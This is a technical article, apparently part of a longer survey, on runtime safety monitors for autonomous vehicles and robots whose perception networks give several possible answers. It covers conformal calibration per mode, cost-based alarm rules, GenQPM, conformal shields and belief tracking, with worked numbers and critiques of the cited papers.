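The benchmark was a circle around the predicted position, sized by ordinary split conformal prediction on the straight-line error. With a 90% coverage target, the regions for the last time step, five seconds ahead, were smaller than the circle by 68.9% for convex hulls, 66.9% for ellipses and 59.4% for rectangles. All three averaged close to 90% coverage over 10,000 random splits of the data.

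Density estimation took 0.83 seconds and clustering took 0.86 seconds. Fitting took 0.002 seconds for hulls or rectangles and 3.76 seconds for ellipses. These steps happen once, before the vehicle drives. Checking 3,334 positions against the finished region took 0.0029 seconds in total, which is fast enough for a planner. A region covering five time steps together took 28 seconds to prepare and was 68.2% smaller than one from an earlier method for time series.

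The circle is an easy benchmark to beat here because the predictor expects the vehicle to carry on straight, so a circle around its prediction must be large enough to reach both turns. Some of the reduction in size may also come from using shapes that fit better, rather than from using several shapes. In a second test, which predicted a fighter jet's altitude and pitch angle, the regions were 31.7% to 60.9% smaller than the benchmark. Tumu and colleagues attribute this to better handling of the two variables' different units.

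A more serious limitation for a monitor is that the shapes stay at the same offsets from the prediction in every case, so the region includes a left turn even when the road has no turning. In the distance example, a piece 12 m nearer than the estimate would help with this wall but would be wrong for a wall 30 m behind the person. The method is therefore best suited to one kind of scene at a time. Its first step also keeps only the densest cells, so if left turns made up 3% of the runs, they would probably be left out and never get a shape.

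### What 95% on average permits

None of these scores guarantees anything about the person alone. The table shows their results when every case looks like the person-or-wall frame, with a weight of 0.03 on the person, and the network's distribution is exactly right. All four sets contain the true distance in 95% of cases.

| Score | 95% set | Share of persons inside the set |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 18.3 to 21.0 m | 0% |
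| CQR | 8.5 to 21.0 m | 17% |
| Density | 18.8 to 21.2 m | 0% |
| Distance from the nearest mode | 7.0 to 9.0 m and 19.0 to 21.0 m | 95% |

Two of the sets reach the target by covering 97.9% of the walls and none of the people. The nearest-mode score does well only because the network lists the person as a possible answer in every frame. If it listed only the wall, the 3% of cases with a person would have errors of about 12 m, all within the permitted 5% of misses. Calibration would then return 18.8 to 21.2 m, which would pass a test of overall coverage.

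Average coverage is called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stronger and requires 95% coverage for every image. Izbicki and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee this without strong assumptions, and that a practical compromise is to guarantee 95% coverage within groups of similar images. This would fix the fog example but not the example with the person. All the frames with the person behind the table look the same, so each of the four sets already has 95% coverage for that exact image. Error bounds that depend on the vehicle's state have the same limitation.

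### Calibrating each mode separately

To protect the person, the builder has to group the calibration cases by their true distance, for example into "near" (under 12 m) and "far" (everything else), and find a separate threshold from each group. For a new image, the set keeps each possible distance whose score is within the threshold for its group. If the obstacle really is near, the score of its true distance is comparable with those of the near calibration cases, so the set contains that distance at least 95% of the time. The same holds for far obstacles.

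Calibration in fixed groups is also called Mondrian calibration. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026) uses it with groups based on which kinds of input are available or how much the predictions from those inputs disagree. Unlike those groups, the near and far groups are not known before the prediction, so the set has to combine the pieces from both. GenQPM also calibrates a separate interval for each mode.

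With the density score, using separate thresholds for near and far obstacles puts the person back in the prediction set. The near threshold is now much lower than the far one, so the set becomes 7.0 to 9.0 m and 19.0 to 21.0 m even at a weight of 0.03. The coverage targets can also differ, such as 99% for near obstacles and 90% for far ones.

Separate thresholds can't supply information that the network lacks. If the network lists only the wall, the near cases have errors of about 12 m, and the near threshold rises to 12.8 m. The set then includes everything from 7.2 to 12 m, in clear frames as well as ambiguous ones, so a vehicle that brakes for any near piece would brake every time. This failure is at least easy to see, and it shows the builder that the network needs more training on such scenes.

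### How many examples each mode needs

The position k can't be larger than the number of calibration cases, or the set has to include every possible distance. This requires

n ≥ (n + 1)(1 − α), which means n ≥ 1/α − 1

For 95% coverage, a builder needs at least 19 examples of the mode. With 19, the near threshold is the largest of their errors, and a new error has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding it. If the mode makes up 3% of cases, the builder has to collect about 630 cases (19/0.03) to expect 19 examples, and about 900 to be 95% sure of getting them. For 99% coverage, the minimum is 99 examples, which takes about 3,300 cases to expect.

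Nineteen calibration examples are enough to make the prediction set finite, but too few to make its coverage dependable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the coverage guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a builder might have collected. Long-run coverage with the one set collected will be somewhat higher or lower. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of this coverage, which has a variance of α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when the scores have no ties. For 95% sets, this gives the following figures.

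| Examples of the mode | Cases to collect for a 3% mode | Standard deviation of the true coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | about 630 | 4.8 percentage points | 14% |
| 99 | 3,300 | 2.2 percentage points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 33,300 | 0.7 percentage points | practically 0 |

*A Gentle Introduction* suggests that 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes. For a monitor, that should mean 1,000 examples of each mode that matters, which requires a much larger calibration set. A builder with fewer examples can choose a stricter threshold so that coverage reaches the target with a stated probability. In the two-peak test of Wu and colleagues, CQR reached 80% coverage in 44% of trials, while their method reached it in 80% of trials, as designed.

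Covering a whole path takes still more data. In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divide the permitted miss rate by the number of time steps, so that the chance of missing at one or more steps stays within the total. With 50 steps and a target of 95%, the region for each step may miss only 0.1% of the time. This needs at least 999 examples, and collecting that many for a mode that occurs in 3% of cases takes about 33,300 cases. The regions can also become far too large. When Chen and colleagues divided the miss rate this way using the straight-line error, coverage was 99% whether the target was 80%, 90% or 95%.

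### When the calibration cases stop matching the road

All of these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Lindemann and colleagues define this as having the same joint distribution in any order, so one couldn't tell from the scores which case came last. Independent draws from one fixed distribution meet this assumption.

Consecutive video frames are usually not independent calibration examples. Two hundred frames of one person crossing the road show the same coat, light and background, so they provide little information about the next person. The 19 calibration examples should therefore come from 19 separate encounters, and all the frames from one drive should go either into training or into calibration.

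Moving to a new place can break the assumption in two ways. One is that the modes become more or less common. Suppose a builder calibrates with the density score where persons make up 3% of the ambiguous cases, then sends the vehicle to a street where they make up 30%. If the images and the network's outputs are otherwise the same, the sets still cover 97.9% of walls and no persons, so overall coverage drops from 95% to 69%. Calibrating each mode separately avoids this drop, because coverage is then 95% for persons and 95% for walls, however common each is.

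The calibration fails if the network's errors within a mode change. If dusk makes the network place its near peak at 10 m when people are still at about 8 m, the near piece runs from 9.0 to 11.0 m and contains only about 2% of those people. This shift isn't visible in the calibrated set, so the builder needs labelled cases from dusk to detect it.

Wu and colleagues warn that coverage guarantees may degrade under severe distribution shift, although their prediction sets kept their coverage in a test on unusual photographs. The calibration and test images came from the same collection, so the photographs differed from the network's training data but not from the calibration cases. To learn how well the sets will transfer, a builder should calibrate at some sites and measure coverage at others.

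The vehicle's own behaviour can also change the distribution. Lindemann and colleagues assume that their robot's actions don't affect how pedestrians move, which they consider approximately true for cautious driving. If the calibration data come from drives without the monitor and the monitor makes the vehicle brake earlier, pedestrians may step out more often, and the old errors no longer represent the new ones. The builder then has to collect new calibration cases with the monitor switched on.

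## How a monitor decides when several answers remain possible

A calibrated prediction set shows where the obstacle may be. To decide what the vehicle should do, the monitor also needs the weight of each mode, the safety margin under each mode, and a list of the actions still available. The safety margin is positive when the plan meets the requirement and negative when the plan violates it. In the running example, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the 12 m the vehicle needs to stop, so driving on has a margin of −4 m if the obstacle is the person and +8 m if it is the wall.

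The list of actions matters because some of them stop working as the vehicle gets closer. At 10 m/s, with the delay and deceleration used earlier, the vehicle can't stop within 8 m. If it brakes at once, it still hits the person at about 6.3 m/s. Braking removes 60% of the impact energy, so it is much better than driving on, but an alarm 4 m earlier would have prevented the collision.

### Three rules for raising an alarm

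The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any mode has a negative margin. It doesn't use the weights, so they don't need to be calibrated. If the builder has calibrated near and far obstacles separately, the set contains the true distance for at least 95% of near obstacles, and the rule raises an alarm for all of those.

The rule causes many false alarms. In 1,000 frames where the person has a weight of 0.03, the vehicle brakes every time, and in 970 of them the obstacle is a wall. The rule also depends on what counts as a mode. A network with bins gives every distance some probability, so the builder has to ignore peaks below some minimum weight. If that minimum is 0.05, the monitor ignores three hazard modes with weights of 0.04 each, although their combined probability is 0.12.

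The second rule avoids this by adding up the probability of all outcomes with a negative margin:

P(violation) = Σₖ wₖ × P(margin < 0 | mode k)

The monitor raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold t. With t = 0.05, the vehicle brakes when the weight assigned to the person is 0.3 and drives on when it is 0.03. But the rule provides no basis for choosing 0.05 over 0.01.

The third rule gets the threshold from the costs. Let p be the probability of a violation. Braking for a wall has a cost C_false, which includes the risk that a following car hits the vehicle. Driving on towards a person has a cost C_miss, the extra harm compared with braking. The expected cost is p × C_miss for driving on and (1 − p) × C_false for braking, so braking is cheaper when

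C_miss / C_false > (1 − p) / p

At p = 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.97/0.03, or about 32. Braking therefore pays if a miss costs more than about 32 times as much as a false alarm. At p = 0.3, a ratio of 2.3 is enough. Solved for p, the same condition gives the threshold:

t = C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The table compares the rules when a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of about 0.01.

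| Frame | Any unsafe mode | Probability of at least 0.05 | Cost ratio of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with weight 0.3 | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Person with weight 0.03 | Brake | Drive on | Brake |
| Person with weight 0.001 | Brake | Drive on | Drive on |
| Walls at 20 m and 32 m | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |

The cost rule is the best of the three if the weights are right, because it is the only one that accounts for harm. It also works for more than two actions. The monitor computes the expected cost of each action a, Σₖ wₖ × C(a, k), and picks the action with the lowest expected cost. The costs can then differ between modes, so hitting a person can have a higher cost than hitting a cardboard box.

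When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold is low, and weights that small are hard to check. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is about 0.001. Suppose a builder collects 3,000 separate scenes in which the network gave a person a weight just below that, and none of them contains a person. The true share of scenes with a person could still be 0.001, because there would then be a 5% chance of finding none. A builder who can't collect that many scenes should probably use the any-mode rule wherever earlier testing has found a hazard mode, and accept the false alarms.

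### Safety margins for requirements that cover a period of time

For an obstacle straight ahead, one distance and one limit are enough. Other requirements cover a period, such as "stay more than 5 m from the other car for the next 20 time steps". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such requirements. It also provides a way to compute a safety margin, which its users call robustness, for any predicted path:

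- For a single condition, such as a distance above 5 m, the margin is the distance minus 5 m.
- For two conditions joined by "and", it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "or" it is the larger.
- For "not", the margin changes sign.
- For "always", it is the smallest margin in the period, and for "eventually" it is the largest.

For the requirement "always more than 5 m from the other car", the margin at each step is the distance minus 5 m, and the overall margin is the smallest of these. If the distances over four steps are 9, 7, 6 and 8 m, the margins are 4, 2, 1 and 3 m, so the overall margin is 1 m. If the car comes within 4 m at any step, the overall margin is at most −1 m. Taking the smaller of two margins makes sense only if they are on comparable scales. A margin of 2 degrees can't be compared with a margin of 1 m until the builder decides how many degrees matter as much as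 a metre.

Every predicted path now has a single margin, and if the paths fall into distinct groups, the distribution of margins often has several peaks too. A single interval covering all the margins has the same weaknesses as the interval from the person to the wall.

### GenQPM and one interval per mode

GenQPM is a monitor that predicts a separate range of margins for each mode. Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, built it for systems such as a vehicle approaching a junction, which may turn left, turn right or go straight on. It works as follows:

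1. Train a diffusion model on recorded paths, so that it can generate random future paths from any starting state.
2. Generate many future paths for each calibration state, and use a mode classifier to sort them into left turns, right turns and so on.
3. Compute the safety margin of every generated path. Within each mode, take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the margins as a first interval, for a target of 90%.
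4. Compare these intervals with the margins of real calibration paths in the same mode, and apply the conformal correction to each mode separately.
5. During operation, generate paths from the current state, sort them, and output one corrected interval per mode.

If the requirement changes, the builder has to recompute the margins and the corrections but can keep the diffusion model. The mode classifier can be a fixed rule or a trained network. With a trained network, the coverage guarantee applies to the modes as the network labels them, which may not be the true modes.

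Cairoli and colleagues tested GenQPM on simulated data, with 3,000 training paths, 600 calibration states and 200 test states. In the first case, a signal settles at one of three levels, only one of which is acceptable. Three cases took place at a crossroads, and in the last a robot moved around a room with obstacles. The table compares a single interval for all modes with GenQPM when its mode classifier is known to be correct. GenQPM's width is the total length covered by its intervals.

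| Requirement | Width of one interval | Width with GenQPM | Coverage in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal settles at the acceptable level | 23.20 | 10.80 | 90.5%, 90.4%, 89.9% |
| No right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 99.7%, 95.3%, 96.0% |
| Keep away from the other car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 93.9%, 86.6%, 89.4% |
| Both of these, and keep away from a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 97.3%, 92.6%, 95.6% |
| Avoid obstacles in a room | 1.09 | Infinite | 86.2%, 90.1%, 90.3%, 88.0% |

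Interval width fell by about half where the modes had clearly different margins. For the signal, the single interval ran from about −15 to 5, so it doesn't show which level is safe, whereas GenQPM put a short interval around each of the three peaks. At the crossroads, GenQPM always identified the right turn as the unsafe mode. When a pedestrian might cross, the interval for going straight shifted towards negative margins.

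For the distance to the other car, GenQPM's intervals were 18% wider in total than the single interval. Every margin in that test was positive, so splitting the modes was not needed to show that the vehicle was safe, but it did show that one mode had larger margins than the other two.

The room had four modes, two of them rare. Few of the generated paths fell into the rare modes, and in some states the interval became infinite. A single infinite interval makes the average width infinite, so the table doesn't show how common the problem was. An infinite interval includes negative margins, so a monitor with the any-mode rule would raise an alarm every time one appeared. Cairoli and colleagues suggest training the diffusion model to generate paths for a requested mode, or steering its samples towards that mode. Both methods would produce enough paths but wouldn't make up for a lack of real examples.

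The paper also says that coverage always met the target in every mode, but its figures include 86.2%, 86.6% and 88.0%, against a target of 90%. With only 200 test states, a shortfall of three or four points may be due to chance. A builder should still measure the coverage of each mode rather than assume it.

GenQPM doesn't output mode weights, but the monitor doesn't need them when the vehicle chooses the mode. At the crossroads, it can compare the intervals and rule out the right turn without knowing how often vehicles turn right. The vehicle can't choose whether the pale shape is a person or a wall, though. Intervals of −5 to −3 m for the person and 7 to 9 m for the wall would be the same whether the person's weight was 0.3 or 0.03, so the monitor can't decide from them whether to raise an alarm unless its builder accepts the any-mode rule. The share of generated paths in each mode would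 be an estimate of its weight, but Cairoli and colleagues don't test how accurate it is.

### Alarms that come in time

If a vehicle needs three seconds to stop, its monitor must raise the alarm at least three seconds before a collision. In *Multimodal Model Predictive Runtime Verification for Safety of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Aurandt, Jones and colleagues include this deadline in the requirement that their monitor checks. At each time step, the monitor first tries to reach a verdict from recorded sensor data. If it can't reach one by the deadline, it adds predictions for K possible futures, one step at a time, until the verdict is clear. It discards these predictions at the next time step and makes new ones.

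The monitor supports two of the three rules. Without probabilities, it uses the any-mode rule, so a basic condition such as "the vehicles are more than 1.7 m apart" counts as true only if it holds in all K futures. An added operator applies a probability threshold instead, for example "the probability that the vehicles stay more than 1.7 m apart for the next 30 steps is at least 90%".

In the version without probabilities, the wording of the basic condition matters. Under Aurandt and colleagues' definitions, "collision" is true only if every future has a collision, so "not collision" is true if even one future avoids it. A monitor checking "never a collision" therefore raises no alarm unless all K futures collide at the same step. Writing the requirement as "always more than 1.7 m apart" gives the intended result, an alarm if any future brings the distance to 1.7 m or less.

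A more serious flaw is that the monitor multiplies the probabilities of successive time steps as if they were independent, although a mode usually lasts for many steps. In one of Aurandt and colleagues' worked examples, the monitor checks whether a condition holds at two steps in a row, given two possible futures. The condition holds only at the second step in one future and only at the first in the other, so the probability should be zero, but the monitor calculates 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08.

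Multiplying per-step probabilities as if the steps were independent can cause errors in both directions. Suppose a hazard mode has a weight of 0.03, and the plan is unsafe throughout the next 30 steps if that mode is the true one and safe throughout otherwise. The probability of staying safe is 0.97, but the product is 0.97³⁰, or about 0.40, so a monitor with a 90% threshold raises a false alarm. When the requirement is that something eventually happens, the monitor makes the more dangerous error of overestimating the chance that the requirement will be met. Suppose another car either clears the junction at once or blocks it for the next 15 steps, with equal probability. The chance that the junction is clear at some point is 0.5, but the monitor would calculate 1 − 0.5¹⁵, which is more than 0.9999. A monitor can avoid both errors by checking the whole requirement in each future separately,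 then adding up the weights of the futures that meet it.

Aurandt and colleagues tested the monitor on two driving tasks. In the first, a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car had to avoid an opponent. The monitor checked 216 possible futures, each extending 30 steps ahead, and had to decide 15 steps in advance. Predicting and deciding together fitted within the 50 ms available on a small onboard computer. However, the opponent's futures were random manoeuvres, each given a weight of 1/216, so a 98% threshold required at least 212 of the 216 to be safe. This is not the same as a 98% chance of safety.

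The second task used recorded city traffic and neural networks that predict six paths for each vehicle. In one example at a junction, the network gave a probability of about 0.97 to a left turn across another vehicle's path, and the monitor reported a violation. None of the six networks tested could handle 16 vehicles within 100 ms on the small computer. For one vehicle, the fastest took 37.8 ms, compared with 0.69 ms for the random manoeuvres. The monitor's own calculation took less than a millisecond with 36 futures, so prediction accounts for almost all the time needed to follow several modes.

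The neural networks' accuracy also limits what any alarm rule can achieve. In 12.5% to 16.2% of cases, depending on the network, none of the six predicted paths ended within 2 m of where the vehicle went. Even the any-mode rule can't respond to a mode missing from the list. Aurandt and colleagues report no rates of false or missed alarms, so their tests show that the monitor can run in time but not how often its verdicts are right.

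### Actions that are safe under every mode

Besides braking hard or driving on, the monitor can sometimes choose an action that is safe whichever mode is true and causes little delay. Suppose the pale shape comes into view earlier, when it is either a person at 20 m or a wall at 32 m. If the vehicle slows gently, at 3 m/s², its speed will have fallen to 6.3 m/s by the time the person would be 8 m away, and it will then need 5.3 m to stop. If the shape turns out to be the wall, the vehicle can speed up again at the same rate, having lost about half a second.

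Slowing down can be worthwhile at weights too low to justify an emergency stop. Suppose slowing down is a tenth as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, and missing a person is 100 times as bad as such a stop. Slowing down is then better than driving on if the weight given to a person being there is above 0.001, while an emergency stop is better than driving on only if that weight is above 0.01. Slowing down also gives the camera time to take more pictures, which may change the weights.

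Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, turned this idea into a general method that uses a shield, a component that removes unsafe actions from the controller's options. They first build a shield for a system that always knows its true state s. This shield allows an action a if the risk σ(s, a) is at most a limit λ. The risk is the probability of reaching a failure state soon after the action, assuming the system makes the best possible choices from then on.

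A real perception network can't identify the true state with certainty, so Scarbro and colleagues use conformal prediction to obtain a set of possible states. The shield then allows only the actions that are safe in every state in the set, which is the conservative rule that Or describes.

They tested this on a small simulated robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft. Its position was divided into five classes and its heading into three, and it had three possible actions: left, right or straight on. A network estimated the classes from camera images. The team counted how often the network produced each set of states, then used a program called a model checker to calculate the chances of failing, getting stuck or finishing over runs of up to 30 steps. For comparison, they also analysed a system that used only the network's single best estimate.

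The conformal shield generally reduced the chance that the robot would leave the taxiway or turn too far. With sets meant to contain the true state 95% of the time, the robot also finished more often than with the comparison system. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets were larger, and often no action was safe for every state in them, which Scarbro and colleagues call being stuck. At these levels, the robot failed less often than with the comparison system, which never got stuck, but it also finished less often. Stricter risk limits also made the robot more likely to get stuck.

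Modes that are far apart are especially likely to cause this, because they can call for opposite actions. Suppose an aircraft is either at the left edge of the taxiway or at the right edge, with these made-up risks:

| Action | Risk at the left edge | Risk at the right edge |
|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Steer right | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Go straight on | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a limit of 0.1, no action is allowed in both states. Scarbro and colleagues leave the response to the builder and list options such as taking another reading, halting or calling a human operator. If the aircraft can't halt, it could choose the action with the lowest worst-case risk, which is going straight. But if the left edge has a weight of 0.95, steering right has an expected risk of only 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064. Reliable weights are therefore useful even to a monitor built to favor actions that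 are safe under every mode.

The shield's guarantees are limited. Scarbro and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total risk only for a system with perfect perception that never gets stuck. Over n steps, this limit is 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is 96% for λ = 0.1 and 30 steps. They leave the proof for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield, like any monitor that changes the system's behaviour, can make the calibration data outdated. They suggest recalibrating with the shield switched on, perhaps several times.

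### Steering around several regions

A robot that can move in any direction has too many possible actions to list, but it can instead avoid every region that might contain an obstacle. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (Du, Kim and Lyu, 2026) develops such a method for indoor robots. An inverse perception contract is a component that turns a perception output into a set that should contain the true obstacle. Earlier versions used a single ellipse (or ellipsoid in three dimensions), and the new one uses several.

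A small network reads a map of the points that the robot's depth camera assigned to obstacles. It outputs up to seven bell-shaped components, each with a centre μₖ, a matrix Σₖ that sets its size and direction, and a weight. Each component gives an ellipse made up of all positions y for which

(y − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (y − μₖ) ≤ 5.99

With the value 5.99, each ellipse contains 95% of its own component's probability. The controller plans a few steps ahead and must stay out of every ellipse, so in effect it applies the any-mode rule when choosing a path.

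Barrier functions keep the planned path outside. A barrier function h is positive outside an ellipse, zero on its edge and negative inside. At each step, the controller has to satisfy

h(next position) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current position)

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the robot can use up at most half of its remaining h in one step, so it can approach the ellipse but not enter it. The controller lowers γ, and so keeps the robot further away, when nearby obstacles have low confidence.

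Anyone who implements this from the paper has to correct a sign. With a and b as the half-lengths of the ellipse, and u and v as the robot's position along its two axes, the printed function is

h = 1 − (u/a)² − (v/b)²

This is positive inside the ellipse and negative outside, the opposite of what Du and colleagues describe in the text. With the printed sign, a robot outside the ellipse would have to move towards it at every step. The correct function is (u/a)² + (v/b)² − 1. The simulated robots did avoid obstacles in most runs, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

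In the navigation tests, a run counted as a success if the robot reached its goal without a collision within 500 steps.

| Obstacles | One ellipse | Two ellipses | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chair and a sofa | 38 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Two sofas | 37 of 50 | 43 of 50 | 45 of 50 |

The mixture did best in both settings. Its paths were also shorter, because the robot could pass through gaps that a single large ellipse would have closed. But it beat the best alternative by six runs in one setting and two in the other, which could be chance. For a single chair, one ellipse was more compact and also covered almost all of the obstacle.

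These results provide little evidence about scenes like the person and the wall. Most of the components describe the shape of an obstacle, such as the two arms of an L-shaped sofa. Both arms are there, and the robot has to avoid both. Training fits the weights to the obstacle's points, so a weight of 0.3 means roughly that 30% of the points belong to that component, not that there is a 30% chance of an obstacle there. A monitor can't use such weights in the cost rule.

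Du and colleagues also claim that their average training loss is at least as large as the share of obstacle points the set misses, but this can fail. The loss uses a smooth version of "inside the ellipse", which is close to 1 well inside, 0.5 on the edge and close to 0 far outside. Each obstacle point's loss is −log of the combined value for all ellipses. With one ellipse of weight 1, a point just outside the edge counts as a full miss but has a loss of only about 0.69 (−log 0.5). If every point were there, the average loss would be about 0.69 and the miss rate 100%.

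The claimed limit is simple to repair if the weights add up to at most one. Every missed point then has a loss of at least 0.69, so the miss rate can be at most the average loss divided by 0.69. The paper requires each weight to be at most one but doesn't clearly require their sum to be. If all seven weights were 1, a point just outside all seven ellipses could have a loss of less than 0.01. The measured coverage is better evidence than the claimed limit. In each of the four types of scene tested, the mixture covered at least 95% of the obstacle points in more than 97% of the time steps. A builder who needs a guarantee could enlarge the ellipses by conformal calibration on separate scenes.

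## How to follow several possibilities over time

The alarm rules in the previous section use the probabilities from a single frame. A monitor that starts afresh with every frame keeps braking for a wall as long as the network gives the person a weight of 0.3. A small change in that weight can also make the monitor raise an alarm and cancel it a tenth of a second later. Later frames often contain clues that earlier ones lacked. To use them, the monitor keeps a belief and updates it with every frame. The belief is the monitor's probabilities over the possible true states, given everything it has observed so far.

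### Updating a belief

Suppose the pale shape comes into view when it is either a person at 20 m, with probability 0.3, or a wall at 32 m, with probability 0.7. The vehicle drives at 10 m/s and its camera takes ten frames a second, so both distances shrink by 1 m per frame. The vehicle needs 12 m to stop, which leaves eight frames before it must brake for a person. Each update has three steps:

1. **Predict.** Move every possible state forward to the time of the new frame. The person is now at 19 m and the wall at 31 m.
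2. **Weight.** Multiply the probability of each state by its likelihood, which is the probability of getting the new output if that state is the true one.
3. **Normalise.** Divide by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one again.

In symbols, the new probability of state s′ after an output z is

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) × Σₛ b(s) P(s, s′) / C

where b is the old belief, P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ between frames, O(z | s′) is the likelihood, and C is the total over all states.

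The likelihoods come from the estimate distribution, the spread of outputs for a known true state. Suppose the network outputs the wall's distance in a third of the frames that contain a person and in nearly all frames that contain a wall. Each such output favours the wall by 3 to 1. If the starting probabilities are 0.3 for a person and 0.7 for a wall, the first such output gives weights of 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Dividing by their sum, 0.8, gives probabilities of 0.125 and 0.875. After five such frames, the probability of a person is about 0.2%, provided the frames are independent.

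The prediction step can also move probability between answers. If the chance that someone steps out from behind a parked van is one in a thousand per frame, the probability of a person levels off at about 0.0005, no matter how many frames suggest an empty road.

If a network outputs a full predictive distribution, the monitor needs to divide each output by the share of that answer in the training data before combining frames. This turns the output into a likelihood, because the output already reflects how common persons were in the training data. Suppose persons made up 30% of such scenes and the network outputs 0.3 for a person and 0.7 for the alternative in five frames because none of them contains any clue. The belief that a person is present should stay at 0.3, but without the division, multiplying the five outputs and normalizing lowers it to 1.4%.

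### Frames that repeat one mistake

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if, for a given true state, an error in one frame doesn't make an error in the next frame more likely. Errors caused by the scene break this condition because their cause persists between frames. A pale coat is still pale a tenth of a second later, and the marking that caused TaxiNet's errors in the morning kept causing them until the aircraft left the runway.

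If the network mistakes the person for a wall because of the coat, it will make the same mistake in frames two to five. The output "wall" in those frames then has a likelihood of 1 whether the shape is a person or a wall, so they add no information and the probability of a person stays at 12.5%. A monitor that treats the five frames as independent calculates a probability about 70 times too low and lets the vehicle continue towards the person.

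Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose the network always misses one person in ten and misses the others at random in each frame, for an overall miss rate of one in three. The table shows the probability that a person is present after each frame the network labels as a wall.

| Frames reporting a wall | Independent errors | One person in ten always missed | One repeated mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
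| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 6.4% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 12.5% |

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is a probability of about 1%. With independent errors, the monitor's probability drops below this threshold at the fourth frame. In the middle column, the probability levels off at 4.1%, so it never drops below the threshold.

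To get the middle column, the builder splits "person" into two states, a person whom the network detects in most frames and a person whom it never detects. The builder gives these states starting probabilities of 0.27 and 0.03, then applies the ordinary update. The share of people whom the network never detects, here one in ten, is hard to estimate because doing so takes separate encounters with people. Even after 20 encounters without a persistent miss, the rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. A builder without such data can count a run of similar frames as one and wait for something that could give a different result, such as a new viewing angle or a reading from another sensor.

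### What the belief has to store

Many tracking systems use a Kalman filter, which represents the possible distances with a single bell curve. For the person at 20 m and the wall at 32 m, the curve is centred at 28.4 m with a standard deviation of 5.5 m. The network then reports 32 m, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 m. The update moves the centre to almost exactly 32 m and shrinks the curve's standard deviation to 0.5 m. The person is now 24 standard deviations from the centre, so a single frame has ruled out a hazard that should still have a probability of 12.5%.

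The filter does no better if the next frame shows the person at 19 m. It averages this reading with its prediction of 31 m and puts the obstacle at about 25 m, where there is nothing. Many filters also discard readings far from the prediction as outliers, so they would throw away the first frame that showed the person.

Storing a mixture of bell curves avoids this, but the mixture grows. If each output has two possible explanations, every update doubles the number of components, so two become 64 after five frames. Merging components that nearly coincide limits this growth and does little harm. Dropping components with low weights also limits it, but can remove a rare hazard mode, because its weight is low.

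A particle filter stores the belief as many sample states, called particles, and regularly redraws them so that likely states get more particles. With 1,000 particles, a hazard with a probability of 0.002 gets two on average, and each redraw loses all of them about 14% of the time. Once they are gone, the filter can't recover that possibility from later frames. The builder can prevent this by reserving some particles for each hazard mode and giving them lower weights.

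For a single distance, bins are simpler, and no mode can disappear by chance. With 64 bins, an update takes at most about 4,000 multiplications, which is negligible next to running the network. With several variables, the number of bins becomes impractical, as it does for network outputs.

### Combining a belief with the risk of each state

An alarm also depends on what could happen next. In Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, each state s has a risk r(s), such as the probability of a crash within a fixed number of steps. The monitor's estimate is the average of these risks, weighted by the belief:

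risk = Σₛ b(s) × r(s)

If driving on leads to a crash with probability 0.9 when the shape is a person and 0.001 when it is a wall, then a 0.125 probability of a person and a 0.875 probability of a wall give a crash risk of about 0.113.

The main example is a plane about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. Between sensor readings, the vehicle either stays where it is or moves to the next position, each with probability 1/2. The sensor reports the next position with probability 1/3 if the vehicle stayed and 3/4 if it moved. After such a report, the updated probabilities are 4/13 that it stayed and 9/13 that it moved.

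But the vehicle's driver may have received an order to wait, and the probability of such an order may be unknown. A Markov decision process can model this situation because it includes probabilities where the builder has them and leaves other choices open. A cautious monitor has to consider every way the open choices could have gone and report the highest risk.

Junges and colleagues show that tracking beliefs can become impractical, because each way of resolving the choices leads to a different belief. They construct models with 2n + 1 states in which the monitor must keep 2ⁿ beliefs, which is more than a million for 41 states. The monitor can discard any belief that is a weighted average of others, since the highest risk never depends on it alone. This saves a lot of work in practice, but the number of beliefs can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

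Discarding improbable states doesn't solve the problem either. In a small example from Junges and colleagues, the monitor rounds a probability of 1/4 down to zero, and the next output is possible only in the state it removed. The monitor then assigns probability zero to the output it has just observed. Junges and colleagues point out that there is no limit on how wrong the estimated risk can become after such a step.

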